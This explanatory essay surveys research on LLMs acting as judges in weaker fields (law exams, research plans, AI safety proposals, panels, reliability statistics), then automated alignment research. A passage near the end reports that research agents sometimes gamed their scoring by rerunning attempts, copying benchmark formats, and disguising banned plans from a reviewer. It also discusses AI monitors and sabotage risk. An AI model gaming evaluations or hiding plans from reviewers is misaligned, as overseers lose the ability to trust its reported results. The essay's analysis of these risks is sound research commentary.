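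The model overrated how realistic the problems were and underrated how hard they were. Someone who had learned maintenance from manuals and never worked on a gearbox might make the same mistakes. But there were only 30 problems, the judge was a 2025 model, and it rated exam questions rather than answers to them. The human raters also seem to have come from the small group that wrote the problems, which could have raised their agreement.

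An AI judge did better in German law. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used 15 exam cases, each with one solution by a person, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers graded each of the 45 solutions on a 100-point scale without knowing where it came from. The AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, used the same grading scheme and also had an expert's reference solution.

The judge's grades correlated at 0.76 with the average of the three reviewers' grades and typically differed from it by 10.8 points. The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. We estimate roughly from the published figures that a fourth human reviewer's grades would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.73 and typically differ from it by about 13 points. By this estimate, the judge was about as close to the reviewers as another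 reviewer would have been.

Much of this success came from solutions that people wrote, where the correlation was 0.76, compared with 0.64 for solutions that models wrote. On the part of the grade for whether the legal result is correct, the correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.62.

Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge could stand in for each of the five human reviewers, by comparing how well the judge and that reviewer matched the others. The judge could replace three of the five on human-written solutions but none on model-written ones, where five other judge models did no better. Greater disagreement among people doesn't easily explain the failure, because the test compares the judge with people on the same solutions. The small sample might, because no reviewer graded more than 21 solutions and the test is hard to pass with so few. Even the result of three out of five is uncertain,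 with a range from about one to nearly all.

One possible reason for the difference is that clumsy writing and weak reasoning often go together in students' work, so a grader that looks only at the writing still gets many grades right. Models write fluently even when they get the law wrong, so this approach would work less well on their answers.

### High marks for judgments that failed the exam

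Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a fictional case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the 2025 exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*. The official committee and GPT-4o both graded the results. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and grading criteria taken from the committee's documents. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

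| Judgment written by | Substance, out of 90: committee | Substance: GPT-4o | Language, out of 10: committee | Language: GPT-4o | Total: committee | Total: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 85 |

GPT-4o's scores for the two larger models' texts were within a point of the committee's on language but at least 50 points too high on substance. The gap was widest on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave all three texts 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave all three 28. The committee found that the texts cited articles that don't exist and applied real articles to the wrong issue. Bielik's judgment was dated earlier than the appeal it decided.

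GPT-4o also failed to rank the texts. Its grades for the best and worst texts differed by 5 points, while the committee's differed by 29, so subtracting a fixed amount from its grades would not have corrected them.

This is close to a pure case of a judge rewarding style and missing substance. Karp and colleagues report that the judgments looked legally valid to the examiners too at first glance, and that the errors emerged on closer reading. The comparison used three texts and one judge that was already dated in 2025, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models. There is no figure for how far two committees would differ, but they would be unlikely to differ by 77 points on a text like Bielik's.

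### What a reference answer changes

A reference answer is a trusted solution that a judge can compare with the work it is grading. In the worked example, the judge guessed whenever it couldn't solve a question. With a correct reference answer, it only has to check whether the two answers match, which it may be able to do even in a field where it has very little knowledge. Its score in the weaker field could then rise from 77% to 95%, the same as its score on questions it can solve.

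*No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on 1,200 model responses that people had marked as correct or incorrect. Judges could agree well with people overall and still struggle on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a correct reference answer written by a person helped. With good references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references.

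A reference answer still requires expertise, because someone who knows the field has to write it. Once written, it can be used to grade many answers, which saves experts a lot of work on an exam but none on a question that will only come up once.

Grading against a reference solution also works less well when there are several good answers. In the German law study, the judge disagreed with the reviewers most about presentation and about solutions that reached their result by a different route from the reference. Compared with the reviewers, it gave lower grades to solutions that shared more of their text with the reference, so it wasn't simply rewarding similar wording.

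A reference may not help at all. On the Polish exam, GPT-4o was given the correct analysis and still accepted the wrong articles. Comparing two legal arguments is harder than matching two numbers because it requires recognising which differences matter, and that takes some of the knowledge the reference was meant to replace.

### The same answers under checkable and subjective criteria

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, changed only the criterion, whereas comparing German law with Polish law changes the judge, the task and the graders. Three people and five judge models rated the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. One criterion was whether the answer met the stated requirements of the task, which a rater can largely verify. The other two, which the researchers class as subjective, were whether the language was acceptable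 and whether the answer contained made-up content.

| Criterion | Correlation, judge with person | Correlation, person with person | Judge's share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's requirements | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| No made-up content | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Acceptable language | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

People also agreed less on the subjective criteria, but the drop was larger for the judges, so low agreement among people explains only part of the judges' weakness. The models may well have known less about what makes Tamil or Odia sound natural than about whether an answer had the requested parts. Otherwise, a gap in their knowledge of a subject can't explain the difference between the rows, because they answered in the same languages about the same subjects throughout.

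Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the models agreed with one another on the subjective criteria about as well as people did.

### Weak research plans that models approve

Judging a research plan before anyone has carried it out is harder, because there is no result to compare it with. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract the hypothesis and planned experiments, without the results, from 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The conference's reviewers had rated the soundness of the full papers. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed and dropped those with ratings in the middle of the scale. They then asked 12 models whether each plan was sound.

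With the ordinary instructions, the models approved on average 92% of the strong plans and 74% of the weak ones. When told to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36% of the strong plans and 20% of the weak ones. The gap between the two rates was 18 points with the ordinary instructions and 16 with the strict ones, so the strict instructions made the models approve fewer plans without making them any better at telling strong plans from weak ones.

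The reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't, so the comparison may have been unfair. For 327 of the plans, Ho and colleagues therefore asked a machine-learning researcher with expertise in the area to judge the same text the models saw. The models still approved 65% of the plans these experts judged unsound.

Only one expert judged each plan, and the study doesn't claim to show the best that humans can do. But we can work out from its percentages how often the experts agreed with the conference reviewers, and compare that rate with the models' on the same 327 plans.

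| Who judged the 327 plans | Approved, of plans the reviewers rated strong | Approved, of plans the reviewers rated weak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the area | 58% | 8% | 50 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ordinary instructions | 83% | 46% | 38 points |
| Average of 12 models, ordinary instructions | 84% | 65% | 18 points |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 27% | 16% | 11 points |

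The experts were much harsher than the models and much better at telling the two groups apart. They agreed with the reviewers on about 80% of the plans, so the task can be done fairly well from the plan alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed more than half of the gap between the average model and the experts, and newer models might do better.

These models write much of the code in machine learning, so their weakness at judging plans in that field is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with it. They do detect gross errors. When the researchers altered 100 strong plans so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. But the models miss ordinary flaws, such as a weak baseline or a badly chosen measure. A tool that searched the literature for them did not fix this, and at its most balanced setting it still approved 66% of the weak plans.

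### Choosing between AI safety proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested a similar ability in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. Nobody can yet check the answers to many of the field's questions because they concern future systems, so the researchers used experts' preferences instead.

The study began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a fellowship program at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have prompted them, and the team added some of its own. One question was, in effect, why defences that do well on tests of malicious instructions still fail against new attacks. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions, 135 in all.

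Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each set of three proposals. After scoring alone, the four split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Because the pairs held separate discussions, one pair's preferences could be checked against the other's.

Before the discussions, two researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, they agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the first researcher was strongly confident. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by making strong confidence a better sign that others would agree.

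Baig and colleagues' final test used 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one strongly confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart, and no proposal appeared in more than ten pairs. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as that researcher did in an estimated 77% of pairs, but this estimate often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. In the 50 pairs where one of the other researchers had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

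The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models of the time on other tasks, scored near chance. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. If all 19 models had guessed independently, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60% too.

However, Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it scored 69%, which is unlikely by chance. If that 69% also came from the highest effort, it matched the researchers on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question.

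On the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, the models seem to have judged how well each proposal answered it, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Their explanations relied on this in 42% of cases, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Neither problem seems to come from a lack of knowledge about AI safety.

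Arguably, neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models typically used at most a few thousand tokens per comparison, far fewer than they would use on a serious programming task. They also had no discussion stage, although several models could in principle debate the proposals. The study therefore compared quick opinions, and more careful reviews by either side might give different results. More time would probably help the researchers too, since in 17% of the disagreements they discussed, one of them had misread the proposal.

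### Telling ignorance from disagreement among experts

A score of 60% can mean very different things depending on how much the experts agree. Suppose there is a best choice in each pair and every expert finds it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 77% implies that q is about 87%, so a perfect judge would match one expert's choices 87% of the time. A model that matches them 60% of the time finds the best choice in about 64% of pairs, which is a real shortfall. But agreement of 53%, the figure before discussion and filtering, implies that q is only 62%. A perfect judge would then match an expert's choices 62% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time would be nearly perfect.

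The formula is too simple for real proposals, since some pairs are harder than others and experts from the same program may share opinions. But it still shows why we can't use a judge's agreement with one expert to detect a loss of field knowledge unless we also know how well the experts agree with one another.

In the recorded discussions of safety proposals, only 9% of disagreements arose because someone didn't know about earlier research. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Perfect knowledge of the literature would resolve the first kind of disagreement but not the last. Because some researchers had rated proposals outside their narrower areas of expertise, Baig and colleagues recommend that future studies keep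 them to those areas. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from researchers judging less well outside their expertise.

Graders of law exams also disagree with one another. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams in German law on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by 6.5 points on average, and only 42% of marks were within a point of the average. A judge model could differ from any one of these graders by several points without knowing less law than they do.

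### Doing and judging by the same model

The clearest way to compare declines in doing and judging work would be to have one model do both on the same tasks in several fields. Existing studies allow only partial comparisons. In German law, GPT-5.4-mini's case solutions averaged 59 points, compared with 50 for people working without AI, and its grades were about as close to the reviewers' grades as another reviewer's would have been. Both abilities were near the human level, but the model itself assigned the scores behind both averages, including those for its own solutions.

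In industrial maintenance, Claude Opus 4.6 came within seven points of the experts at diagnosing engines and within four on safety questions. The judge model disagreed with the experts nearly twice as much as the experts disagreed with each other. Models seem to be worse at judging this work than at doing it, but the judge was an older model than Opus 4.6.

The Polish study found a larger gap within a single specialty than any of these studies found between fields. Besides grading the exam, GPT-4o read 101 real cases and extracted formal details, such as whether the appellant had notified the public body. It answered the yes-or-no questions correctly about 98% of the time. So it could check whether a document recorded a notification, but not whether a judgment cited the right law.

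Outside their strongest fields, models probably lose the ability to judge work more slowly than the ability to do it when the work can be checked directly or compared with a good reference answer. When they have to notice what is missing or decide which argument is stronger, they can judge poorly even in fields where they do well. In those cases, the subject of the work is a weak guide to how reliable their judgment is.

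## Deciding when a model may evaluate work in a field where it is weaker

Suppose a judge model screens 1,000 submissions, 200 of which have a serious flaw. In its strongest field, the judge catches 90% of the flawed submissions and passes 90% of the sound ones. In a weaker field, it catches 70% and passes 80%.

| | Strongest field | Weaker field | Weaker field, 400 flawed submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
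| Flawed work accepted | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Sound work accepted | 720 | 640 | 480 |
| Flawed share of accepted work | 2.7% | 8.6% | 20% |
| Sound work rejected | 80 | 160 | 120 |

The judge's two rates fall by 20 and 10 points, but the flawed share of what it accepts more than triples. The last column adds a further effect. If models also wrote the submissions and are weaker in the same field, more of the work will be flawed to begin with. In general, if f is the share of submissions that are flawed, c the share of flaws the judge catches and p the share of sound work it passes:

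flawed share of accepted work = f(1 − c) / (f(1 − c) + (1 − f)p)

Whether it is tolerable for 8.6% of accepted submissions to be flawed depends on how much harm a flaw does. The judge accepts 36 sound submissions for every flawed one in its strongest field, but only about 11 in the weaker one. If accepting a flawed submission does 20 times as much harm as accepting a sound one does good, acting on the judge's approvals is worthwhile in its strongest field but harmful in the weaker one.

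Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model should evaluate work in its weaker field. In that field, the judge gives the right verdict on 78% of the 1,000 submissions. A judge that approved everything would be right on 80% and would miss all 200 flawed ones. Anyone deciding whether to use a judge therefore needs to know both how often it catches flawed work and how often it rejects sound work.

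*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Louis Zhu, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each, and 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. The model gave credit for 10.4% of the missing points but denied credit for only 0.1% of those present, so nearly all its errors were lenient. Of the 85 errors, 25 were on just five of the 130 checklist lines. A user who knew only the error rate would not have known that the judge was lenient or which lines to rewrite.

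### How little a small check proves

Experts can estimate a judge's rates by checking some of its verdicts. If 80 out of 100 are correct, the judge's true rate could still be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, at the 95% confidence level. Checking twice as many verdicts doesn't narrow the range very much. In Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the best judge matched the human label on 68% of 200 technical answers, which is compatible with a true rate between 61% and 74%.

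The catch rate, the share of flawed submissions that the judge identifies as flawed, matters most and is even more uncertain, because only flawed submissions count toward it. If a check of 100 submissions includes 20 flawed ones and the judge catches 18, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With a range that wide, experts could barely distinguish the judge's performance in its strongest field from its performance in the weaker one. To estimate a catch rate of 90% to within three percentage points, they would need about 400 flawed submissions, or 2,000 submissions in all if a fifth are flawed.

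Experts could save time by planting flaws in sound work, but planted flaws may be too easy to spot, as they were for GPT-5.4 in the study of research plans.

One test that needs no experts is to show the judge two answers, then swap their order and ask again. In the study by Yang and colleagues, MiniMax-M2.7, the newest of four MiniMax models, changed its verdict on 14.7% of pairs. One of the two verdicts must have been wrong each time, so its error rate across both orders was at least 7%.

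A consistency test can rule a judge out but can't show that one is accurate, since a judge can be consistently wrong. Zhu found that a standard reliability coefficient from exam statistics was 0.52 for both the model's verdicts and a perfect answer key. The coefficient mostly reflected how varied the answers were.

Agreement between judges has the same limitation. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had five models score the feedback that small AI coaches wrote for invented dental hygiene students in made-up scenarios. On six of seven measures, they found no detectable difference between how well two of the judges agreed with the commercial models and how well the commercial models agreed with each other. But no dental hygiene expert had graded any of the feedback, so all five judges could have shared the same misconceptions. They propose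 using their procedure to narrow down the candidate judges before experts spend time on them.

### Carrying evidence from one subfield to the next

Experts can't check hundreds of verdicts in every subfield, so it would help to know how much results in one subfield should count towards another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues offer one way to estimate this in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). They designed their statistical method, HIP-LLM, for a model's success on tasks, but it would work equally well for a judge's verdicts, which are also either right or wrong.

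The method assumes that subfields of the same field have related success rates. Each rate comes from a distribution with an average, μ, and a strength, ν, which acts like a number of extra observations. If μ and ν were known exactly, the estimate for a subfield in which the judge got C of N verdicts right would be:

estimate = (C + μν) / (N + ν)

Suppose a judge averages 80% accuracy across chemistry but gets only 5 of its first 10 verdicts right in polymer chemistry. If ν is 50, the field's average counts as much as 50 verdicts, so the estimate for polymer chemistry is 75%. If ν is 5, the estimate is 60%. If ν is 50 but the judge has gotten 100 of 200 polymer chemistry verdicts right, the estimate is 56%, because those verdicts now outweigh the field's average.

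In practice nobody knows μ and ν, so the full method updates them using the results from every subfield in the field. It also lets an assessor enter ranges instead of exact starting beliefs, and reports the lowest and highest resulting estimates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an assessor who expects a success rate of 80% to 90%, with a confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. Putting those ranges into the simple formula, along with the 5 correct verdicts out of 10, gives an estimate between 73% and 86%. If the judge is right only half the time in polymer chemistry, this whole range is far too high.

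HIP-LLM treats fields as independent, so a model's results in law don't change the estimate for coding. The reason given is that the two fields rely on different skills and training data.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Across thousands of open models, those that did well in one subject mostly did well in the others, so a model's results in law are some evidence of how well it codes. A model's success rates can also differ widely within a field. In the researchers' own data, GPT-4o scored 91% on one reading test and 55% on another, though they classed both as reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same tests. GPT-4o would succeed on about 87% of the work if a tenth of it resembled the second test and the rest resembled the first, but on only about 59% if nine tenths resembled the second. HIP-LLM accounts for this by weighting each subfield by how often its tasks come up, but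 the user has to know those weights.

Pooling results across subfields did not clearly improve accuracy in a simulation where the researchers knew the true overall success rate. With the correct weights and the smaller samples, treating each subfield separately gave an error of 0.8 percentage points. HIP-LLM, which pools results, gave an error between 0.4 and 1.2 points, depending on its starting assumptions. But every simulated subfield had at least 100 results, and pooling should help most when there are only a few results per subfield.

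Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that real dependencies are more complicated, and they let users regroup the fields. Grouping by task may be better, since accuracy depends more on the kind of task than on the subject. A judge's record at comparing physics answers with a reference solution is probably a better guide to its accuracy on the same task in chemistry than to its accuracy at judging research plans in physics.

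### Choosing the judge for each item

When many people answer the same question, the best remedy for a weak judge is often a reference answer, but an expert has to write it. For work that is new each time, another option is to choose the judge likely to be most reliable on that item. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Jury-on-Demand, a system that does this with a pool of ten models.

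They started with texts that people had already scored. For each judge and each quality being judged, they trained a small program to predict whether the judge's score would match the human one, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. For a new text, the system picks the judges with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, weighted by that reliability.

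One task was to judge whether an answer was supported by its source documents. Li and colleagues measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two sets of scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

| Method | Agreement with people (tau) | Pairs in the same order, if there are no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Jury-on-Demand | 0.68 | 84% |
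| All ten judges, weights fitted to human scores | 0.65 | 83% |
| Best single judge | 0.63 | 82% |
| All ten judges, plain average | 0.58 | 79% |

The best judge depended on the criterion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, but among the weakest at judging whether it was complete. The three judges that the researchers examined closely all did worse on longer answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in particular often accepted unsupported claims in them.

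The important test for a judge in an unfamiliar field is whether the predictions still work on new material. Li and colleagues left out one collection of texts at a time, trained the system on the others and tested it on the missing one. On six of the seven collections, it beat the plain average by 0.03 to 0.10 and the best single judge by only 0.01 to 0.03. On the seventh, a set of news summaries, it scored 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the plain average.

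The left-out collections contained different texts but involved the same tasks, so the change was much smaller than moving from chemistry to law. The system also needs human scores to learn from, and a field with few experts has few such scores.

### Sending doubtful cases to experts

Experts can also use predictions of reliability to choose which verdicts to check. In the weaker field of the opening example, the judge accepted 700 submissions, 60 of them flawed. Suppose experts have time to re-examine 100 of the 700 and identify every flawed submission among them. If they choose at random, they will remove about 9 flawed submissions, and 7.4% of the remaining accepted work will be flawed. If they check the 100 acceptances where the judge's confidence was lowest, and these include half the flawed submissions, 4.5% of the remaining work will be flawed. To match the strongest field's 2.7%,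 those 100 would have to include 42 of the 60 flawed submissions.

The gain therefore depends on whether the judge is less confident when it is wrong. On unfamiliar topics, the small models trained to predict their own accuracy reported confidence that mostly followed how consistent their answers were, so a mistake they made every time would get high confidence and never reach an expert. Jury-on-Demand has an advantage here because it estimates a judge's reliability from comparisons with human scores, not from the judge's own reports. Its best judges had higher predicted reliability on items the jury scored correctly than on items it scored incorrectly. Experts should still check a random sample of the confident verdicts, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes among them.

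### Why panels of models disappoint

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. With five judges, that rises to about 94%. A panel of non-experts could then make up for the accuracy each judge loses in a weaker field.

However, models' mistakes are far from independent. Yang and colleagues asked the same judge about each item several times and measured how strongly its errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs of answers, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models.

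If a judge with 80% accuracy gets an item wrong, a second vote from it will also be wrong 76% of the time at an error correlation of 0.7, compared with 20% if the errors are independent. Yang and colleagues use a formula that accounts for this correlation. It predicts that a panel of three votes from the same judge will be right 80.5% of the time and a panel of five 80.7%, so four extra votes add less than a percentage point. On the tricky pairs, the formula's predictions for real panels were typically off by 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independence.

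Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, though repeated votes from one model are an extreme case. In the 2025 tests of Jury-on-Demand, the plain average of all ten judges agreed with people less than the best single judge did. Weak judges probably explain some of that difference, and shared gaps in knowledge could explain more, since different training datasets tend to lack the same facts.

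When Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B debate the much stronger GLM-5.1, the pair did no better than GLM-5.1 alone. Accuracy rose by 24 points from the first round, to 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% on the same test by itself. The researchers also warn that part of the gain could come from how their program handled unreadable answers.

A model's mistakes are probably less correlated with a specialist's than with another model's, so adding one specialist to a panel may help more than adding several models. The panel votes don't show this directly, because the panels included no people.

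### Automated research on measurable problems

AI companies already use models to monitor other models and look for attempted misuse, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. They also want models to do more of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this work has results that anyone can measure, while some depends almost entirely on judgment.

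In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten common, measurable failures, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. They gave each failure to a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had roughly half an hour on one graphics processor, and a team could work for up to 48 hours.

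The researchers designed the scoring to make shortcuts difficult. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and they combined the scores so that a method scored zero unless it improved every one. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. They also hid one benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvements were real.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. Methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the people. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

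Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair contest because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The automated score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and improved its behaviour on all ten failures at once. The improved model scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. A weaker model can therefore substantially improve a stronger one when the outcome can be measured well.

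The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, about 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

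Repeated attempts are a particular danger when the judge is fallible. Suppose an agent submits ten different flawed proposals, and the judge's errors on them are independent. A judge that catches 90% of flaws has a 65% chance of letting at least one proposal through, and a judge that catches 70% has a 97% chance. An error rate that an organisation would accept for single submissions may therefore be far too high for an agent that can keep trying.

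The benchmarks replaced a judge's opinion about which ideas were good. In the test of choosing between safety proposals, where models had only their own judgment to rely on, the best model matched a confident researcher's choice only 60% of the time.

### From checkable work to conceptual work

People disagree about whether a model's success on measurable problems justifies trusting its work in the rest of alignment research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the main argument that it could, under certain conditions, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025).

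Carlsmith separates empirical research, which people can test by experiment, from conceptual research, which they can evaluate only by thinking and arguing. Training a model to deceive less is empirical, while working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet is conceptual, as is much of the overall argument that a new system is safe. Experts have a good record of reaching agreement in sciences such as physics and biology, where experiments correct them, but a much weaker one in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future.

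The argument has two steps. AI can probably take over empirical alignment research first, because people can tell whether it is any good. People could then direct a huge amount of this automated work at the problem of evaluating conceptual research. Carlsmith suggests several experiments of this kind:

- Put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, and test whether people who miss them can find them with a model's help.
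- Keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training, then test whether physicists from other areas can use the model to reproduce them.
- Train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still check, to learn how it might behave on problems they can't.

Carlsmith is discussing research at the level of the best human experts, which should be easier to evaluate than superhuman research. He treats deliberate sabotage by the AI as a separate problem. He also expects commerce to help, because companies that want AI to design drugs or business strategies will face similar evaluation problems. But he warns that their solutions might come too late and that alignment mistakes could be harder to undo. A company that deploys a dangerous system may not get a second chance, as it would after a failed training run.

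Using AI to do conceptual research would be circular if people had to do that research first to build the AI. Carlsmith argues that people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He is cautiously optimistic that building a good automated researcher will take mostly empirical work, though he accepts that it might also need conceptual advances.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue against a plan partly inspired by Carlsmith's. They say automated research could produce a convincing but false conclusion that a system is safe, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone.

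One argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people often misjudge. Training an AI on human approval teaches it to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. The AI may also make mistakes that no person would. For example, it might save a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name.

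Studies that are each likely to be correct can still lead to a wrong conclusion if their errors are correlated, which is also why panels perform worse than expected. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding a system safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, which may be mistaken, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research, because copies of one model would do much of it.

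Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, because people might discover the error only after deploying a dangerous system.

A related objection is that human evaluators may not be able to judge the work either. In the notes to the essay, Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk. Yudkowsky points out that he and another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, have argued honestly for a decade, and onlookers still can't tell who is right. It would be even harder for them to judge the arguments of an AI that might be lying. Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because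 people can verify its results.

Carlsmith accepts that human judgment of conceptual work is weak, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that training on easier tasks might carry over to harder ones. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could know that the training had carried over. Carlsmith thinks experiments on problems of increasing difficulty would provide good evidence, but Bowkis and colleagues stress that the last step, from the hardest problems people can check to those they can't, will always be a prediction.

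The evidence so far gives little reason to assume that trust in a model automatically carries over from one kind of work to another. The automated researchers' methods worked on a secret benchmark and on larger models, but those tests were new measurements of the same failures. When the task changed from solving problems to judging proposals or research plans, strong models often did poorly. Human judgment is an unreliable standard too, since safety researchers who scored proposals separately agreed on which was better only 53% of the time. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* also warns that people may stop checking after a run of good results.

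A good record on checkable work is a reason to give a model more checkable work, but the model should pass tests of its conceptual judgments before anyone relies on them. Carlsmith's string theory experiment is a good template for such tests. A version for mathematics could use a new batch of unpublished problems like the ten in *First Proof*. Mathematicians from other areas would judge the proofs, first alone and then with a model's help, and the specialists' reports would be the answer key. The experiment would measure how much worse people's judgment is outside their own field and how much of that loss a model can make up.
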